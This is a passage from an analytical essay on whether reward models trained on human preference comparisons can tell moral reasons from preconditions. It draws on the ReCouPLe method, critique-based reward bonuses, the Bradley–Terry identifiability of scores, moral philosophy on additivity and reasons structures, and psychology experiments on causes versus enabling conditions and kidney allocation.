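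Their method, ReCouPLe, represents the robot's behaviour as a list of numbers, φ. A language model converts the description of the task into another list of the same length, θ, and the stated reason into a third, ψ. The reward is the product φ·θ, which multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

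φ = φ∥ + φ⊥, where φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ.

The reward splits in the same way, into φ∥·θ and φ⊥·θ. During training, the reason's part has to predict the user's choice by itself. A strict version of the method also pushes the two options' remaining rewards towards equality, so that they can't explain the choice. A looser version only requires the reason to account for more of the difference between the options than the remainder does.

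The researchers tested this with a simulated robot that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red for one task and always blue for the other. For the test, they swapped the colours.

| Method | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, tasks learned separately | 54% | 83% |
| Choices only, tasks learned together | 60% | 82% |
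| Choices and reasons, without the split | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63% | 81% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82% | 94% |

Every method scored at least 94% with the original colours, so ordinary test data would not have revealed the difference. The method that used reasons without the split, an extension of the approach of Peng and colleagues, did hardly better than using choices alone. Collecting reasons is therefore not enough unless the model also uses them to limit how it explains the choices.

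With four tasks instead of two, the results were more mixed. The strict version was best at picking up the larger cube but scored 86% at pulling it, compared with 91% for the method without the split. The gains were larger when the robot learned from camera images. Accuracy at picking up the larger cube with swapped colours rose from 53% with choices alone to 96%, and accuracy on a new task without training data of its own rose from 55% to 66%.

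These tests distinguished reasons from spurious features, but none involved a precondition. If a judge recommended a gift "because she needs the money", the giver's spare money would fall into the remainder, along with anything irrelevant. The strict version would rightly discourage the model from rewarding spare money for its own sake, but spare money should still determine whether her need counts. The network could learn this by making the part that corresponds to her need depend on the giver's finances, although only if the comparisons included people with and without money to spare. ReCouPLe has no separate component for this dependence.

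Reasons for rejecting a gift could cause a different problem. If a judge advised against a gift "because he can't afford it", ReCouPLe would treat the lack of money as the reason for that choice. It could not record that the lack of money had only stopped the recipient's need from being a reason to give.

### Rewarding good critiques

Generative reward models can mention reasons and preconditions in their critiques, but developers usually train them by rewarding only the correct choice between two answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a model with only two options can often guess correctly. In one of their examples, a model correctly chooses between two accounts of the French Revolution, citing the better structure of the one it chooses. It also writes that both accounts are factually correct, but the human judge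 had rejected the other one because it contained errors.

In many models, between 20% and 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, as measured by similarity to human judges' critiques. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since superseded, and 44% for one small model. In mathematics, where guessing is much harder, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have made good points that the human judge didn't mention.

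The proposed solution gives a model no reward for a wrong choice, a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and a bonus if the choice is correct and the model's critique matches the human one. Another language model extracts the main points of both critiques and calculates an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's points that the human also made) and recall (the share of the human's points that the model also made). A score above 0.5 earns the bonus. In a check on 49 examples, this procedure judged 86% of critiques correctly, compared with 49% when the same language model was asked directly whether a critique was good.

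Two models trained with the bonus became better both at choosing and at writing critiques. This is some evidence, from language models rather than robots, that information about reasons improves verdicts. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the bonus where no human critique was available. They report that this did about as well as using human critiques throughout.

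However, the bonus does not depend on whether a point is a reason or a precondition. Suppose a human judge writes that the friend needs money and that the man can spare it, while a model's critique mentions only that he can spare it. The critique's precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. It earns the full bonus even though it omits the only reason to give. A critique that mentions only her need would score the same. So a generative reward model can state preconditions in its critique, but this training would not teach it to distinguish them from reasons.

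### Relying on what people say

All methods that ask for reasons depend on people giving accurate ones. If a user preferred a box for its colour but said it was for its size, ReCouPLe would train the model to attribute her choice to the wrong feature. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge assuming that reasons are reliable and easy to obtain. None of the reasons in their tests came from people. In the tests with cubes, the reason was always that the cube was larger. In the test on a new task, a program picked the reasons at random, favouring the features that had contributed most to the difference in reward.

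The researchers did check whether the method needs many reasons or a particular wording. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the strict version still scored 78% at picking up the larger cube after the colours were swapped, compared with 54% for choices alone. With sixteen different wordings of the reason, it scored 87%, slightly better than with one. These results help answer the objections that reasons are too expensive or too vague. They don't help if the reasons are false, and neither does the researchers' suggestion of asking for reasons only where they would be most informative.

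Wang and colleagues' method has a similar weakness because it uses the human critique as the standard. Comparing only the main points prevents trivial complaints from counting, but a model would still earn its bonus by repeating a human judge's mistake. This objection applies less to Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method. Users don't have to explain a choice they have already made, and in the twelve-person study they could inspect what the robot had learned and give it a low rating if it was wrong.

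Even an accurate reason may leave out its preconditions. A judge who advises the man to help his friend will probably say that the friend can't pay her rent, but may not think to add that the man has money to spare. A follow-up question could reveal this precondition: "Would her rent still be a reason for him to give if he had only enough money for his own?" The answer would show whether the judge thinks his lack of money cancels the reason or only outweighs it. The questions about the stove come closest to this, but they cover only how well the robot respects a feature, so the answers may not show whether the feature has stopped mattering or just matters less.

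## What comparisons between options can and cannot reveal

Developers need to ask judges follow-up questions only if they can't infer the answers from the judges' choices. Two calculations suggest that they can't, even with many choices about varied cases, at least for the comparisons that developers normally use to train reward models. Both calculations apply the Bradley–Terry rule to invented numbers, not to data from a study, so they apply to real judges only as far as the rule does.

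### Conditions that both answers share

Judges usually compare two answers to the same prompt. In the rent example, the prompt says whether the friend needs money and whether the man has some to spare, so both answers share these facts. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a term that depends only on the prompt and a term that also depends on the answer:

r(x,y) = c(x) + u(x,y).

The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the gap between two scores:

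r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) = [c(x) + u(x,y1)] − [c(x) + u(x,y2)] = u(x,y1) − u(x,y2).

The term c(x) cancels, so it doesn't affect the predicted choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* states this as a general proposition and warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements.

Comparisons therefore never show whether a precondition is valued for itself. One model might add 3 points to every answer when the man has money to spare, and another might subtract 3. If they agree about u, they predict the same choices for every prompt, so comparisons can't distinguish them.

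Comparisons can expose a model that treats spare money as a reason to give. Such a model adds points only to the answer that advises giving, so the points don't cancel when the two answers are compared. If it adds 2 points whenever the giver has spare money, it predicts that judges will favour giving 88% of the time, even when the friend needs nothing. If judges don't care either way, they will favour giving about half the time, which shows that the model is wrong.

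Asking judges how strongly they prefer an answer doesn't reveal c(x) either. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that learns both the direction and strength of preferences. It defines strength as the difference between two utilities, so the shared term cancels again, and its utilities are only as identifiable as Bradley–Terry utilities. For a fixed list of items, the classical result is that comparisons determine the utilities up to one constant added to all of them, provided that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. But if judges only compare answers to the same prompt, no chain connects different prompts, so each of the four possible prompts in the rent example could have its own constant.

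Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot reveal a constant added to all their rewards. This is harmless if the model only has to choose among those answers, but it matters more if a system can affect which situation it ends up in. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, and proves that adding a constant to the reward can change the best behaviour without changing the predicted preferences. For example, suppose a robot gets −1 for each step until it finishes. Adding 2 to each reward makes every step worth +1, so the robot does best by never finishing. A judge comparing equally long stretches of behaviour would make the same choices under either reward, because both stretches gain the same amount.

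The same paper proves that, in some tasks, choices without noise never contain enough information to recover the best behaviour. A judge who always picks the higher-scoring answer reveals the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. This is a particular problem for modifiers, because a fact that only strengthens a reason doesn't affect these choices unless it changes which answer scores higher.

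### Two facts with interchangeable roles

The second calculation concerns the part of the score that doesn't cancel. Let the preference for giving be the score for advising the man to give minus the score for advising him not to. Suppose this preference is 2 when she needs money and he has some to spare, and 0 otherwise. Judges will then recommend giving about 88% of the time when both facts hold, and half the time in the other three cases.

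With N again for her need and M for his spare money, the preference is 2 × N × M, which is symmetric in N and M, like the earlier formula for the scores. Someone who thought his money was the reason and her need the precondition would predict the same choices. Collecting more choices would make the estimates of the four numbers more precise but no less symmetric.

An audit that reports average effects can make the precondition look more important than the reason. Suppose she is in need in 80% of cases and he has spare money in 30%, independently. Giving him spare money raises the preference by 2 when she is in need and by nothing otherwise, so its average effect is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The average effect of her need is only 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. In an interaction like this, the rarer fact always has the larger average effect, whether it is the reason or the precondition.

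These frequencies also skew the fit of a sum of fixed weights. The best fit is now −0.48 + 0.6N + 1.6M. It gives a preference of 1.12 for a gift from a man with money to a friend who needs nothing, but only 0.12 for a gift from a man without money to a friend in need.

Real preferences are unlikely to be this symmetric, but an asymmetry can also mislead. Suppose a man with no money to spare would lose his home if he made a gift, and that this loss is a reason against giving worth 1 point.

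| | He has no money to spare | He has money to spare |
|---|---|---|
| She needs nothing | −1 | 0 |
| She needs money | −1 | 2 |

His spare money now raises the preference by 1 even if she needs nothing, while her need has an effect only if he has money. His having money removes a reason against giving and allows her need to count. Someone looking for the fact that matters by itself would wrongly conclude that his money is the reason to give and that her need strengthens it.

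### Kagan on paired cases

A common way to find out what a fact contributes is to compare two cases that differ only in that fact. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised how moral philosophers use such pairs. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains the criticism with an example from James Rachels.

Some people believe that active euthanasia is worse than passive euthanasia because killing is worse than letting die. Rachels imagines a man who sets out to drown his innocent cousin and does so. In a second case, the man finds his cousin already drowning and stands by while he dies. Neither case seems morally worse than the other. Rachels concludes that if the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter here, it can't matter in euthanasia either.

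Kagan calls this a "contrast argument" and objects that such arguments rely on an unstated assumption that value is additive, meaning that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. On that assumption, swapping killing for letting die should make the same difference in every case. If factors interact, the two drownings may show only how killing compares with letting die when someone wants the victim dead. In a hospital, killing could still be worse than letting die.

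In the rent example, two equally well-matched pairs lead to opposite mistakes. If she needs nothing, whether the man has spare money makes no difference to the verdict, so someone using a contrast argument would conclude that his finances never matter. If she is in need, his having spare money does make a difference, so they would conclude that it always counts in favour of giving. Looking at both pairs reveals the interaction and avoids both mistakes. But the two pairs contain only the four original numbers, and we can't tell from those which fact is the reason. So even somebody who takes Kagan's advice needs another way to tell reasons from preconditions.

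Brown doubts that additivity itself is the problem. He discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. If the value of "virtuous and happy" were the value of virtue plus the value of happiness, this view would be impossible, since happiness would have to add the same value in both cases. But that rule is absurd anyway. "She is happy and she is happy" is the same proposition as "she is happy", yet the rule makes it worth twice as much, which is possible only if its value is zero.

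The mistake is to count overlapping parts twice. Brown's corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y).

The corrected rule fits the symmetric rent example. It gives her need a value of 4/3 and "she doesn't need money or he has some to spare" a value of 2/3, so the total is 2 when she needs money and he has some to spare. When she needs money and he has none, the second part becomes "she doesn't need money or he has none to spare", which is worth −4/3, and the total is 0. An additive description is therefore available after all, but it is no better at identifying the reason, because his spare money also gets a value of 4/3.

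Brown argues that nearly every non-additive evaluation has an additive counterpart that agrees with it about the values of wholes. He concludes that additivity matters only where some of the parts are "complete", meaning that they could exist on their own. A bicycle pedal is complete, but being red is not, since anything red must be a particular shade of red. One person's being in need isn't complete either, because in any such case another person either has money to spare or doesn't. On Brown's view, what the need is worth in isolation has no practical consequences. People who care about reasons for their own sake may disagree, but they can't settle the matter by comparing whole cases.

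### One set of verdicts, several sets of reasons

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show that this problem is much more general. They represent a moral theory by a relevance function, which specifies which properties matter in each context, and a weighing relation, which specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. They call this pair a "reasons structure". An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties outweighs or ties with that of every available option.

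Schwarz's blog post on their work explains why they separate options from contexts. People care whether taking a biscuit would be polite, but politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the biscuit. So a full description of an alternative must include a context, which is the same for every option in the choice. Reward models have a similar division, with the prompt as the context and the answer as the option. "He has money to spare" is a property of the context, "recommends a gift" is a property of the option, and "meets her need" depends on both.

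The rent example is not theirs, but at least three reasons structures fit it. In each, advice with the relevant property outweighs advice without it.

| Relevant property of the advice | When it matters | Role of his spare money |
|---|---|---|
| It meets her need | Only if he has money to spare | Precondition |
| It puts his spare money to use | Only if she is in need | Part of the reason |
| It meets a need that he can afford to meet | Always | Part of the complete reason |

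Under all three theories, giving is the only permissible option when both facts hold, and either option is permissible otherwise. Their verdicts are therefore always the same, but they differ on why the man should give. Dietrich and List call this "the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where deontic content means a theory's verdicts about what is permissible.

Dietrich and List compare moral theories that give the same verdicts to scientific theories that fit all the same observations. Some philosophers of science think the choice between such scientific theories matters little, and the philosopher Jamie Dreier takes a similar view of the moral ones. Dietrich and List reply that people who think reasons matter should disagree. This is essentially the dispute about whether a value model needs more than correct verdicts.

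They also prove that any theory that makes different properties relevant in different contexts can be replaced by one that gives the same verdicts with a single list of relevant properties. The replacement has no conditions on what matters, but its properties can be more complicated, since they may have to refer to the context, like "meets a need that he can afford to meet".

Verdicts can show that context matters. Dietrich and List use Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small, she must take the small one. No fixed ranking fits both verdicts, because the medium piece would have to both tie with the small one and rank below it. Pairwise comparisons would miss the effect of context, since the guest would always choose the smaller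 of two pieces, which fits a fixed ranking.

Dietrich and List call a theory atomistic if adding the same properties to both sides never changes which side outweighs the other. Every option in a choice shares the properties of the context, so in an atomistic theory these properties cancel, much as c(x) did. If the man's spare money changes the verdict, the theory might be holistic, make different properties relevant in different contexts, or use properties that depend on both the option and the context. Verdicts can show that at least one of these is true, but not which. Dietrich and List read Dancy's remarks on holism as implying the first two, although neither implies the other.

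Restricting which properties a theory may use, for instance to those that are natural, simple or salient to people, reduces the number of possible explanations. Without a restriction, a theory could fit every verdict using properties like "being this option in this context", which explain nothing. A restriction might also exclude "puts his spare money to use", on the grounds that nobody should give money away just to use it up. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement made by whoever chooses the permitted properties and can't be derived from the choices themselves.

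### What could break the symmetry

The rent example is so symmetric partly because it involves one act and two facts. Choices about a wider range of cases provide more clues. Suppose the friend is also getting married, which is a reason worth 1 point to give her money, again only if the man can spare it. With W for the wedding, the preference for giving is M × (2N + W). M now multiplies the sum of the terms for her need and the wedding, which suggests that his having money to spare is a precondition for two separate reasons.

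However, a single reason with two alternative preconditions produces a similar pattern. Suppose the man could pay from his savings or from a bonus, and either would be enough. Her need then multiplies everything else, so somebody looking for a common factor would mistake it for the precondition. One difference is that the need and the wedding together are worth 3 points, whereas savings and a bonus together are worth no more than either alone. This helps to tell the two cases apart if reasons add up and alternative preconditions don't, but reasons don't always add up, as in Tucker's example of the benefits to Bert and Ernie.

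Other acts provide stronger evidence. Her need is also a reason to help her apply for a housing grant, which costs the man nothing. Judges would probably recommend this whenever she was in need, regardless of his finances. Her need would then make a difference without his money, and his money would make no difference without her need. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary comparisons can offer, but it relies on two assumptions:

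- The data must record the other reasons. Having money to spare also makes people more likely to recommend a holiday. If the data include the man's finances but not his wish for a holiday, his money will appear to be a reason to take one.
- A fact must have the same role for different acts. Her need is clearly a reason to help with the application, but a holist could say that the same fact might be only a precondition when the act is a gift.

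Judges could also explain their choices. "Because she needs it" contains information that no comparison does, although judges may give inaccurate reasons or leave out preconditions. The form of the question matters too. Peng and colleagues also trained their reward model on people's feature-by-feature comparisons of the mushrooms. A judge asked which of two givers' finances she preferred would presumably choose the giver with money to spare. The model would then learn to value his money separately, which is the mistake developers want to avoid.

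Finally, judges could compare different situations instead of two answers to one prompt. The term c(x) would no longer cancel, so their choices could reveal whether they value a condition for itself. But this is a poor guide to whether the condition is a reason or a precondition. Most people would prefer the man to have money to spare and his friend not to be in need, yet the reason to give is her need, not his money. Comparing whole plans is more informative, since judges could object to putting a friend in need in order to help her. Even then, their choices would only show which outcomes they value, not which facts are reasons or preconditions.

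### Why removing spurious features does not settle the matter

Methods that remove spurious features are meant to keep any feature that affects the verdict, and both her need and his spare money do. The verdict changes if only his finances change while she is in need, or if only her need changes while he has money.

Even a perfect experiment would therefore still identify both facts as causes of the verdict. A causal diagram of the example has one arrow to the verdict from her need and another from his money, and neither is marked as the reason. If the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* worked perfectly here, it would remove the influence of length and style but keep the product of need and money, in which the two factors are interchangeable.

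A cruder method could do worse. Suppose a developer discards any feature whose average effect differs between datasets, since spurious correlations often don't carry over. The friend is in need in 80% of cases in the first dataset and 20% in the second, while the man has spare money in 30% of cases in both. The average effect of his money falls from 1.6 to 0.4, but the average effect of her need stays at 0.6. The developer would keep her need and discard his money, and the resulting model would recommend gifts that people can't afford. If the frequency of spare money had varied instead, the developer would have discarded the friend's need.

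She could avoid this by measuring the effect of his money separately for friends who are in need and friends who aren't. In both datasets, the effect is 2 for friends in need and 0 for the others, so she would keep both facts and learn how they interact. To find out which fact is the reason, she would still need evidence from other acts or from the judges.

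## Whether human judges supply the distinction

A model trained on human judgements can pick up the distinction between reasons and preconditions only if people draw it when they judge. When Marshall asked Dancy about research on what "the folk" think about moral reasons, Dancy answered that they were unlikely to have a view about a distinction as subtle as the one between a fact's favouring an act and its making the act right, and that he wouldn't attach much significance to their view if they did. Somebody could raise the same doubt about the neighbouring distinction between reasons and preconditions.

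Dancy added that studying how people use a distinction they understand is different from testing whether they can grasp it at all. A value model needs judges who can use the distinction, even if they cannot describe it. Someone who has never heard of preconditions might still treat a friend's need and a giver's spare money differently. The nearest experiments are about causes rather than reasons, so they are only indirect evidence on this question.

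### Causes and what varies

Cheng and Novick (1991), in *Causes versus enabling conditions*, start from a plane crash. Investigators might say that a faulty component caused it, but they wouldn't say that gravity did. Both were necessary for the crash and neither was sufficient alone, so necessity and sufficiency can't explain why people call the fault the cause and gravity a condition.

Their explanation is that a causal question brings to mind a limited set of cases, which they call the focal set. Someone who asks what caused a forest fire is comparing that day with other days in the same forest. Within this set, people work out how much more often the effect occurs when a factor i is present:

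ΔP(i) = P(effect when i is present) − P(effect when i is absent).

People call a factor a cause if it is a plausible candidate and the effect is noticeably more common when the factor is present than when it is absent. Lightning is a cause of fires because they are more common on days when it strikes. Oxygen is there every day, so nobody can calculate how common fires are on days without it. But people know from other settings that fires depend on oxygen, which makes it an enabling condition. Stones make no difference in any setting, so they are irrelevant.

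Cheng and Novick also define a contrast for two factors that work together:

ΔP(i,j) = [P(both) − P(j only)] − [P(i only) − P(neither)].

Each P is the proportion of such cases in which the effect occurs. Swapping i and j doesn't change the result, just as swapping need and money doesn't change their product in the rent example. The distinction between the cause and the enabling condition can therefore come only from the choice of focal set, not from the formula.

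They tested this account against two rivals, one in which people call whatever is abnormal the cause and another in which the cause is whatever the person asking doesn't already know.

In the first experiment, 76 students read about Joan, whose garden is thriving while some of her neighbours' plants are brown. Either her mother or a friendly alien who knows very little about plants asks her why. The students answered in their own words, then read an example that explained the terms and classified several factors as causes, mere conditions or neither.

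| | Alien asks | Mother asks |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned watering | 66% | 32% |
| Mentioned sunlight | 26% | 5% |
| Called watering a cause | 90% | 90% |
| Called sunlight a cause | 18% | 21% |

All the students thought that plants need both water and sunlight. Who asked the question affected what they mentioned but had little effect on how they classified it. Sunlight was the same in every garden, and about 80% of the students called it a mere condition.

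The second experiment, with 78 students, tested whether abnormality matters. In one story, a farmer's five cornfields get the same sun and water, but only some have rich soil. In another, all parts of a yard have the same soil and water, but dandelions grow only where there is sun. About 90% of students called nutrients a cause of the corn's growth, but 7% called them a cause of the dandelions' growth. For sunlight, the figures were 12% for the corn and 93% for the dandelions. Making rich soil or sunlight common or rare in the story made no detectable difference. These percentages exclude the 11% to 17% of students for each story who had a different comparison in mind, but including them didn't change the pattern.

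So people can apply a distinction like this after a single example, which counts against a general doubt that they can make fine distinctions. They are much less likely to volunteer the preconditions. In a further test, 52 participants explained why a couch caught fire, and fewer than 10% mentioned oxygen or that the couch was flammable, even when the explanation was for an alien who knew nothing about fire. A developer who asks judges to explain their verdicts can expect them to mention few preconditions. She would probably learn more by listing facts and asking what role each one plays.

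### A difference in meaning

Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, argue that causes and enabling conditions differ in meaning, whatever happens to vary. In one of their stories, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush. Just as it is going out, Laura deliberately throws petrol on it, and the fire burns down a neighbour's house. They list what could have happened:

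| Mary's cigarette | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| In the bush | Petrol and a fire; no petrol but a fire for some other reason; no petrol and no fire |
| Not in the bush | Petrol but no fire; no petrol and no fire |

The fire can't start without Mary's cigarette, but the cigarette alone isn't enough. Once it is there, Laura's petrol is enough to start the fire, though the fire could also start without petrol. On their account, Mary's act therefore enables Laura's act to cause the fire.

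This gives the right answer in the rent example if the friend might also be getting married. Either her need or her wedding would be enough to make a gift the right choice, but only if the man has money to spare. The result depends on there being another possible reason. If her need were the only one, it would be as necessary as his money, and swapping the two would leave the list of possibilities unchanged.

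The list for the cigarette is also questionable. It allows the fire to start for some other reason only if the cigarette is in the bush, but somebody could have dropped a lighted match there instead. Whoever draws up the list seems to need some idea beforehand of which act is the enabler.

Frosch and colleagues ran three experiments with six stories about wrongful outcomes. In one story, a contractor leaves a lift shaft open, and a man who knows this invites David to step inside. Participants rated, on four five-point scales, how far a person caused the outcome rather than enabled it, how responsible the person was, how long a prison sentence they would give and how much they would award in damages.

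- In the first experiment, one group of students rated the causers and another rated the enablers, with 34 students in total.
- In the second, 20 students each rated the causer in three stories and the enabler in the other three.
- In the third, 32 students read stories that mentioned only the causer or only the enabler.

Causers received higher ratings than enablers on all four scales in all three experiments. The order in which the story introduced the two people made no reliable difference. In the first experiment, participants did not consistently distinguish causers from enablers in a story about faulty brakes, so the researchers rewrote it.

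Frosch and colleagues argue that Cheng and Novick's account can't explain these results, because some enablers in the study did something as changeable as what the causer did, such as renewing a prescription. But whether a factor is constant depends on which cases people compare, and the participants weren't asked which cases they were comparing. A more serious problem is that the causer in both stories above acts deliberately, while the enabler may only be careless. Participants who simply blamed deliberate wrongdoers more would have given similar ratings.

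### Annotators who see only some cases

The two accounts make different predictions about annotators, the people who supply a reward model's training data. Suppose a developer shows annotators a batch of rent cases and asks what made a gift the right choice. We assume that the annotators compare only those cases and know of other possible reasons to give.

| Cases in the batch | If people go by what varies | If the difference is one of meaning |
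|---|---|---|
| He always has money; her need varies | Her need is the cause | Her need is the cause |
| She is always in need; his money varies | His money is the cause | Her need is the cause |
| Both vary | Both are causes, separately or together | Her need is the cause |

For the second row, developers need cases in which the friend is in need and the giver is broke. But if Cheng and Novick are right, annotators who compare these cases with ones in which the giver has money would name the money as what made the gift right. Their verdicts would be useful, but their explanations would treat the money as the reason and the friend's need as the precondition.

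A developer could check this by giving different annotators different batches. If their answers changed with the batch, they would be reporting which facts varied within it. If the answers stayed the same, the annotators might be drawing on a more stable idea of what each fact does. The effect could be weaker than the table suggests, because people may compare a case with others they remember rather than with the rest of the batch.

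In 1996, Cheng and other colleagues tightened the definition of an enabling condition by requiring that the cause make no difference where the condition is always absent, according to the online supplement to *Stability in Causal Relationships*. This rules out modifiers, since a reason that a modifier strengthens still has some effect without it. The reason and the enabling condition can still swap roles, because his money makes no difference to friends who need nothing.

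The same supplement describes experiments on whether people notice that an effect depends on a condition. Participants saw data about imaginary lizards that sometimes get sore antennas. In one version, eating a certain plant raised the rate of soreness from 20% to 80% among lizards that drank salty water, but made no difference among those that drank fresh water. In another version, the plant had a similar effect in both groups. The average effect was about 30 percentage points in both versions, but people were less willing to endorse the general claim that the plant causes soreness when the effect depended on the water. So they responded to an interaction that the average doesn't show. But the instructions helped them notice it by telling them to compare the two tables and pointing out how different the patterns were.

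### Why causes are an imperfect stand-in for reasons

A causal question is about why something happened, whereas a reason counts for or against an act whether or not anyone performs it. The answer to a causal question can therefore leave out a reason, even when the question is why a verdict was right. Suppose that in every case an annotator sees, a promise conflicts with taking a child to hospital. The promise never changes the verdict, so it has no contrast in Cheng and Novick's sense, but it is still a reason.

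Comparisons also affect the two kinds of judgement differently. We can reasonably call nutrients the cause of one plant's growth and a mere condition of another's, because the two explanations concern different contrasts. On Dancy's view, whether a woman's need is a reason for her friend to help depends on the facts of her case, not on which other cases an annotator has just read. Annotators who sorted reasons the way students sorted causes would therefore make mistakes.

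Causal enablers, unlike preconditions, can also be wrong in themselves. Leaving a lift shaft open is negligent, and there is a reason not to do it. People may be able to distinguish the contractor from the man who issued the invitation without being able to distinguish a consideration that counts from one that only allows another to count. If the judge is a language model, its causal judgements may differ from people's anyway.

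### Rules for allocating kidneys

The best evidence on how people describe the conditions in their own moral judgements comes from interviews. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about which patients should receive a donated kidney. The participants first discussed which facts about patients were relevant, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons, explaining their reasoning as they went. The patient descriptions covered years of life gained, number of dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes.

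Half the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before weighing them. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, having heard from the interviewers that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

Two participants came close to stating a precondition. They said that a patient's children matter only if the children are young, or if the patient is young, which they took as a sign that the children are too. The children's age could be a precondition for counting dependents as a reason, or "has young children" could be the whole reason. The patient's age is only evidence of the children's ages, so it should stop mattering once the judge knows how old the children are. If a set of choices left out the children's ages, the patient's age would look just like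 a precondition.

Another participant looked at dependents only if the two patients would gain a similar number of years. This rule also uses "only if", but it might not describe a precondition. A large difference in life expectancy could stop dependents from counting, or it could outweigh them every time.

People also gave different reasons for using the same fact. Some thought that past smoking or drinking predicted how well a patient would look after a new kidney, while others held patients accountable for it. The two groups might make the same choice about a current smoker, but they have grounds to disagree about someone who quit years ago, because quitting weakens the prediction but doesn't change what the patient did. We couldn't tell from verdicts on current smokers alone that the two groups' reasons depend on different conditions.

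Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a fact was relevant. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. The design was partly responsible for this instability, because Keswani and colleagues took the second and third comparisons from an earlier study in which people had often given different answers on different days. Even so, the facts a judge first lists as relevant may not be the ones she ends up using.

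When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving each fact a weight and adding up the weights was closest to what they did. They could say which weights were larger, but not how large they were. A plain sum cannot represent the rule about young children. This somewhat supports Dancy's doubt, since people can apply conditions and still describe themselves as adding up weights.

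### Fitting conditions to people's choices

Several of the same researchers tried to recover such rules from choices. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, use a model with two stages. The first stage edits each fact about a patient, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some". The second combines the edited facts and compares the patients. In one version,

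P(patient A gets the kidney) = σ(Σ hᵢ(Aᵢ; context of A) − Σ hᵢ(Bᵢ; context of B)).

Here σ is the same function that links a reward model's scores to judges' choices, and hᵢ is the editing rule for fact i. The "context" is another fact about the same patient that can change the rule. A precondition could therefore be a context in which the output of hᵢ starts to depend on fact i.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people from two earlier studies and to each of five simulated people whose rules they had written. They trained each model on 70% of the person's choices and tested it on the rest.

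| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Fixed weights (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, fixed weights did almost as well as the two-stage model. The two-stage model had a larger advantage for simulated people, but the researchers had switched the contexts off in that test, so the advantage came from thresholds and similar rules rather than conditions. Overall accuracy is therefore little evidence that people's choices depended on conditions. However, a small difference in accuracy can hide large errors in a few kinds of case, as it did for the pregnant woman and the cat.

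Cousins and colleagues argue that the model's main advantage is that people can read the rules it learns. For one participant, it learned that extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. It predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for fixed weights. These figures varied by 4 or 5 points between repetitions.

The learned rule is readable, but it isn't the only one that fits. Suppose having dependents is worth 4 points, and each extra decade of life is worth 1 point to patients without dependents and nothing to the others. We could equally say that each decade is always worth 1 point and that having dependents is worth 4 points minus the number of decades. A patient with dependents scores 4 either way. In the first description, having dependents removes the value of extra life, while in the second, extra life reduces the value of having dependents. In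 the model, the effect of a patient's drinking also depended on whether they had dependents. This slightly favours the first description, because a single condition then explains both patterns.

It would be strange if having children stopped ten more years of life from counting. Perhaps dependents mattered so much to this participant that they usually settled the choice. One could test this by offering a choice between two patients who both have dependents and differ only in how long they would live. Choosing the patient with more years to gain would show that dependents had only outweighed the extra years in the other cases, while having no preference would show that dependents had stopped the extra years from counting.

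### What people say they value and what they reward

Choosing between patients is a deliberate moral task, but most training data for reward models come from people rating a chatbot's answers, where they may be less aware of what influences them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied this with PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and helpfulness, then put questions to up to four language models at a time and scored each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers.

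Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, was most strongly associated with the score. Among answers to the same question, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points. The figure was 3.69 for similarity to the question, 1.93 for lists and headings, and −2.14 for language typical of refusals and disclaimers. Because these are associations, length may partly stand for something else that people wanted. People did find longer answers more factual and informative.

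Whether people's stated priorities matched their scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used simple features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, people who cared more about a quality did not reward it detectably more. The average difference was 0.09 points (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25). When they used other participants' impressions of the model that wrote the answer, the difference was 0.93 points and clearly above zero. The first result may only mean that counting cautionary phrases is a poor way to measure safety, so it doesn't show that people lack insight into their own values.

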